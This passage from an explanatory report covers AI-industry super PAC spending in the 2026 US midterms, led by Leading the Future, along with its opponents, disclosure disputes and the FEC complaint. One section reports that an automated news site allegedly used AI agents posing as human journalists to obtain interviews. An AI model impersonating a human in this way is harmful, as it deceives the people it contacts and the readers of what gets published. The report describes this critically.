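By Sledge's count, LTF spent $27.38 million on primaries, about 30% of it against Bores. It spent nearly six times as much on that campaign as on its next largest, $1.43 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. Most of LTF's other spending supported candidates, often with a few hundred thousand dollars each.

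The table lists some of its larger expenditures. The amounts come from Sledge, except for Darline Graham's, which comes from Stan and includes money for the general election.

| Candidate | Contest | LTF spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (Republican) | South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million | Lost in November |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (Democrat) | Illinois, 2nd District | $1.43 million | Lost the primary |
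| Melissa Bean (Democrat) | Illinois, 8th District | $1.14 million | Won the primary |
| Chris Gober (Republican) | Texas, 10th District | $747,000 | Won the nomination |
| Andy Barr (Republican) | Kentucky, Senate | $676,000 | Won the primary |
| Aaron Flint (Republican) | Montana, 1st District | $590,000 | Too close to call on 4 November |
| Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 | Won the primary, lost in November |

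LTF also spent $1.13 million on Ben McAdams in Utah, $1.11 million on Ritchie Torres in the Bronx and $960,000 on Jim Kingston in Georgia. All three were seeking seats that one party could expect to win in November, so the primary was likely to decide the seat. Such primaries are a sensible place for an interest group to spend, because fewer people vote in them and the winner may hold the seat for decades. Fox News made a similar point in April, saying that outside money could prove decisive against the primary challengers to Kingston and Flint. It described both districts as reliably Republican, which later proved inaccurate for Flint's.

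The early results were mixed. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reported that the two industries mostly lost in that state. However, more than half of the money went to a crypto campaign against Juliana Stratton, who won the Senate primary anyway, so the total reflects Fairshake's spending more than LTF's.

### The general election

After the primaries, LTF largely held back. It had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and still reported $34 million in cash across its network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. By the end of the campaign it had spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left, figures that Stan takes from WIRED.

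Sledge used federal filings and independent race ratings to calculate that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The figure covers both AI networks and leaves out the last days of the campaign. The final share was probably a little higher. The South Carolina money alone equals about 6% of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent across the cycle, though part of the South Carolina money paid for a primary runoff.

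Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog that wants tighter campaign finance rules, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres. Fear of backlash would explain the caution, especially after the New York primary. LTF also had reason to be careful because it wants allies in both parties, and contested seats decide which party controls Congress. A group that spends millions helping Republicans win those seats can expect Democrats to be unreceptive if they take control.

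The main exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to LTF spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives nearly $4.1 million for Graham's runoff and general election, but Stan wrote a day later and may have had newer filings. Republicans normally win the state comfortably, so LTF may have thought it was taking little risk. Andrews attacked Graham's association with the industry by calling her "Data Center Darline".

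Nationally, the losses don't clearly show how voters felt about AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and Republicans with all kinds of backers lost. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), which found that most Republicans supported by either side of the AI fight had lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But if the Republicans it backed lost too, party seems a better explanation than AI policy. Local ballots on the same day are stronger evidence of public feeling, since voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures.

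### Why a win rate says little

A super PAC can raise its win rate as much as it likes by spending small sums on enough candidates who are going to win anyway.

White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, separated races by how uncertain they were. She counted a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report, a non-partisan forecaster, rated it "Toss-up" or "Lean", and a primary as competitive if polls were close. Of the 171 contests in which crypto and AI super PACs spent money, 61% were safe bets, which received 18% of the money, and 26% were competitive, which received 72%. Counting winners therefore gives the most weight to safe bets, on which the groups spent the least per contest.

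Fairshake's record shows how much safe races can inflate a success rate. After the election, its spokesman claimed a rate of about 92%. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake had spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost.

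White's harshest totals combine AI and crypto spending, so they should not be attributed to LTF alone. On the morning after the vote, she counted nine losses in the twelve competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race. LTF's clearest defeats on her list are Graham and Buckhout, but LTF spent its Buckhout money on the primary, which Buckhout won.

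Still, LTF made many similar safe bets. Think Big spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary in which he led by 15 to 20 points. Such spending makes sense if the aim is to gain or reward a politician's loyalty. LTF also supported Torres and Rob Menendez, both sitting members of Congress. It could benefit from helping them keep their seats if they later voted for federal preemption.

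LTF describes its record in similar terms. It pointed to a run of primary wins in April, and in July its spokesman Jesse Hunt told Axios that the group was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*). When Axios asked about Bores's defeat, Vlasto said only that LTF would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that LTF knew it had not caused the loss. But Vlasto may have seen no advantage in boasting about beating a popular local Democrat, particularly since Lasher was also promising to regulate AI.

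The value of LTF's spending on the candidates it backed will depend on how the winners vote on federal preemption, and the Congress elected in November does not sit until January 2027. Even then, the effect of the money will be hard to isolate, because many of them would have won without it and some would have voted LTF's way regardless. Deterrence will be even harder to measure, because a legislator who quietly drops an AI bill leaves no vote to count. Bores told The Intercept that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

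## How AI safety advocates and watchdogs responded

AI safety advocates objected to Leading the Future as soon as it launched in August 2025. They worried more that it would frighten lawmakers than that it would persuade voters.

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation voiced this worry at the launch. It depends on investors caring more about AI policy than voters do. Many voters want rules for AI, but few choose a candidate on that issue, while investors with billions at stake will spend heavily on it. A legislator who pursues an AI bill may face millions of dollars in attack ads on other issues but would lose few votes by dropping it, so the bill can fail even if most constituents would have liked it.

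Campaign Legal Center wrote in its September 2026 case study that oil and drug companies have also spent heavily to get the policies they want. As evidence that the public disagrees with the AI industry, it cited a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. The poll is weak support for the safety advocates' case, because someone can oppose a nearby data centre without having a view on safety rules for advanced models.

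### Public First

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First in late 2025 to promise lawmakers money to defend themselves if they feared attack advertisements. Gizmodo, citing The New York Times, reported that the plan came out of talks among safety activists, Anthropic employees and donors loosely tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They hoped to raise about $50 million.

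AI safety advocates responded by raising more money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports the group's own total at the end of June, which included $20 million from the previous ten days. Bores lost his primary during those ten days, and the group's organisers attributed the surge to anger at super PACs that attacked candidates like him.

The group campaigns for safety standards, transparency, accountability and whistleblower protections, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*. It also supports export controls on advanced AI chips and opposes LTF's main goal, federal preemption of state AI laws.

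Like LTF, Public First combines a 501(c)(4) with super PACs, but it centres on the non-profit, Public First Action, so its donors are harder to trace than LTF's. Three super PACs are tied to the non-profit: Public First PAC, which works with both parties, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Axios reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC received $3.3 million from Public First PAC and nearly $10 million from the non-profit in the second quarter of 2026. The public can look up the donors behind the $3.3 million, many of them Anthropic executives and employees, but not those behind the non-profit's contribution.

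Bloomberg (2026) noted that Public First, which campaigns for transparency in AI companies, had faced criticism for limited disclosure of its own donors.

Public First spent nearly as much as LTF in the primaries. Sledge put the two networks' combined primary spending at $50.7 million. LTF spent $27.4 million of that, so Public First spent about $23.3 million, more than half of it to help Bores. Legislators elsewhere could not count on as much help, particularly since Public First's three super PACs had only about $2.1 million left at the end of June, compared with LTF's $31.5 million.

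### Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic, maker of the Claude models and one of OpenAI's main rivals, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later reported that the company had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Many people had taken the gift for campaign money, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described it that way in its headline.

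Anthropic gave a second $20 million on 21 July. The company said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence any federal, state or local election (Anthropic, 2026). It told Axios (2026) that it had doubled its support because of increasingly powerful models, including its own Mythos.

The condition probably limits the gifts' effect on elections without removing it. If Anthropic pays for policy work that Public First Action would have done anyway, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. If the group kept to the condition, the nearly $10 million it sent to Jobs and Democracy PAC came from those other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify.

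Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to Public First PAC, which can spend it on elections. Like Greg Brockman's $25 million to LTF, the donation was personal but supported a political position close to his company's. OpenAI itself says it gave no money to any super PAC, while Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit affiliated with three super PACs.

### Whether Public First is also an industry group

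Critics can say that voters are watching two groups of AI companies fight over rules for AI. Campaign Legal Center's case study makes little distinction between them, counting Anthropic with OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz among the donors who gave over $180 million to "industry-affiliated" groups before the midterms. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) likewise describes the spending as a bet by AI executives and companies that they can influence bills in Congress.

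Anthropic has commercial reasons to want regulation. It presents itself as the careful AI company, so rules that require care may be less of a burden to it than to its competitors. Export controls on chips would slow its Chinese rivals.

Anthropic replied in its February announcement that AI developers have a responsibility to serve the public good and "not just their own interests", which any company could say. A better reply is that laws like the RAISE Act apply only to the largest developers, so Anthropic is paying to promote rules that would bind Anthropic itself but not start-ups. This makes it less likely that the company simply wants to burden smaller competitors, but it does not address the watchdogs' objection to AI companies on either side having so much influence over the debate. Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending,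 which Public First depends on as much as LTF does.

The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded by Democratic organisers, avoids part of the problem by raising money from tech workers and labour unions. Miller (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance Challenges Leading the Future in AI Regulation Politics*, reports that it launched on 18 June with $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million. Its filing showed that it had less than $400,000 in cash twelve days later. It had bought some advertisements for Bores by then, but the $5 million probably included pledges as well as money received.

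OpenAI employees pooled more than $200,000 for this group, according to a WIRED report that Yildirim cites. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave LTF. The money mattered more as a public sign that people at OpenAI disagreed with their president than as funding.

### Paid influencers

Other groups tried to make LTF's activities more visible. Demand Progress, a progressive non-profit, built a website that shows the super PAC's spending in each race (*AI Money Watch Tracks Big Tech Super PAC Leading the Future’s Efforts*). The site uses FEC filings, so it cannot show what Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), spends on issue campaigns. Journalists and watchdogs found out about some of those campaigns by other means.

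On 1 May 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that the non-profit Build American AI was funding a campaign that paid influencers to promote the American AI industry and present Chinese AI as a threat. The campaign began with lifestyle influencers. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) says that the advertisements ran on TikTok and Instagram without disclosure and that the campaign's vendors sought out "left-of-center" influencers. According to Transformer, the agency that ran the campaign told Lorenz that it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, one of LTF's two leaders. If so, Vlasto was supervising the work himself, and Build American AI was not acting on its own.

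AI safety groups pay influencers too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that they had approached science educators and people who already make videos about AI, including the hosts of the YouTube channel Veritasium. ControlAI, a British safety non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million from a single paid collaboration. It also sponsored an episode of the popular channel SciShow.

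Paying creators is therefore a poor reason to single out LTF for criticism. Hiding the payments is a better reason, because viewers who know that a political group paid for a video can take that into account. ControlAI discussed its collaborations openly with the newspaper, whereas the public learned of Build American AI's campaign from an investigation.

### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, an investigation by the website Model Republic linked LTF to The Wire by Acutus, an automated news site. The news site allegedly used AI agents that posed as human journalists to request interviews. Tom's Hardware reported that the site had published nearly 100 articles containing real quotations gathered by the fake writers.

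Model Republic found that Acutus's articles closely matched LTF's policy goals and targeted researchers and advocates who were sceptical of rapid AI development. But the similarity is weak evidence of who paid for the site, since many people outside LTF also oppose AI regulation. LTF's connection to Acutus is less well established than Build American AI's connection to the influencers, because in that case the agency itself said who it worked for.

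### Fake AI critics

In the best-established case, The Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies, traced anonymous accounts on X to Build American AI in June 2026. One of them, "@JonathanDoomer", posed as a critic of AI. It posted pro-China opinions and memes that promoted violence as a way to stop AI. Politico later described it as a "strawman" for the arguments LTF thought its opponents were making.

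Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several of the accounts, but said they were not a core part of its strategy. The admission does not establish who approved the posts or whether anyone at LTF knew about them.

Whoever approved it, the "@JonathanDoomer" account deceived people in a different way from the influencer campaign. The influencers promoted the industry's own views without saying who paid them, while the account attributed extreme views to the industry's opponents. A reader who believed the account was genuine would have concluded that people who worry about AI are dangerous.

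### The complaint to the FEC

On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed an FEC complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission, LTF's two affiliated super PACs, hid whom they were paying. Federal law requires a political committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment.

Think Big reported paying $6.5 million, or 96.8% of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission reported paying $4.1 million, or 94.4% of its spending, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website, and Campaign Legal Center found no clients for them outside LTF's network.

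Think Big's filings listed Lantern as the recipient of payments for polling, television advertisements, direct mail and text messages. The complaint alleges that Lantern hired other firms to do that work. If so, the filings omitted those firms, and voters could not tell from them who had made the advertisements.

Knowing which firms a super PAC hires can help detect illegal coordination with a campaign, since both may be using the same firm. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that firms may have wanted to avoid scrutiny for working against AI regulation. Political firms also tend to work for only one party, and politicians may punish firms that help a network supporting both.

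According to the complaint, the total was over $10.5 million and expected to grow. By 26 October, LTF's network had spent about $35 million on the primaries and general election. If its affiliates kept paying through the same two companies, those companies had handled more than $30 million by then. The Tech Oversight Project similarly accuses the parent super PAC of routing payments to its consultants through a company called Prusik Partners.

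The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they complied with the law, Bloomberg reported. A 1983 FEC opinion written for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign may give them a defence. It allows a committee to report a payment to its media firm without listing everyone the firm then pays. The FEC relied on the fact that Mondale's firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail all of those tests.

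The FEC has penalised some campaigns for hiding recipients in this way. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, admitted paying for phone calls through his media firm to keep a company connected to the white supremacist David Duke out of his reports. But in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss another complaint about hidden vendors, partly because they thought a committee had to name the final recipient only if the company in between was a "mere conduit" with no real role.

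On that narrower reading, the case would depend on what Lantern and Summit Ridge did. Their shared registration date and mailbox addresses suggest that they did little besides pass money on. But even according to the complaint, public records do not show whether either company has its own officers or employees. Only an investigation could establish that, and the FEC has been unable to start one.

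The Federal Election Commission (FEC) needs four members to approve enforcement and has had only two since 2025, though its staff can still process new complaints and responses. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported on 2 December that more than 300 cases were waiting. A Senate committee had approved two Republican nominees the day before, and *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) gave 7 December as the expected date of the confirmation vote.

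Even if the Senate confirms both nominees, all four commissioners would have to agree before the FEC could act on the complaint. The law stayed in force while the commission could not enforce it, as Garrett (2025) explains in a Congressional Research Service report. The FEC has five years to seek civil penalties. It could still punish the super PACs and make them name their vendors, but voters did not have that information for the election it concerned.

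### Pressure on Democrats

Some of LTF's opponents tried to make its support embarrassing to accept. In April 2026, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) published a joint letter that urged Democrats to disavow LTF and described its funders as Trump's biggest backers. The Brockmans' $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. partly supports that description.

In September, Democratic campaign staffers wrote to party leaders with a similar demand. Candidates rely on such staffers to run their campaigns, so their complaint was harder to dismiss as the work of an outside pressure group. By then LTF had spent most of its money for the year, including more than $1 million each on several Democrats.

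The staffers asked leaders to reject donations from LTF, but super PACs cannot donate to candidates, so a candidate who disapproves of LTF's advertisements has no donation to return. Party leaders could tell candidates to disavow the group publicly, which might make its endorsement less attractive, but they could not stop it from advertising.
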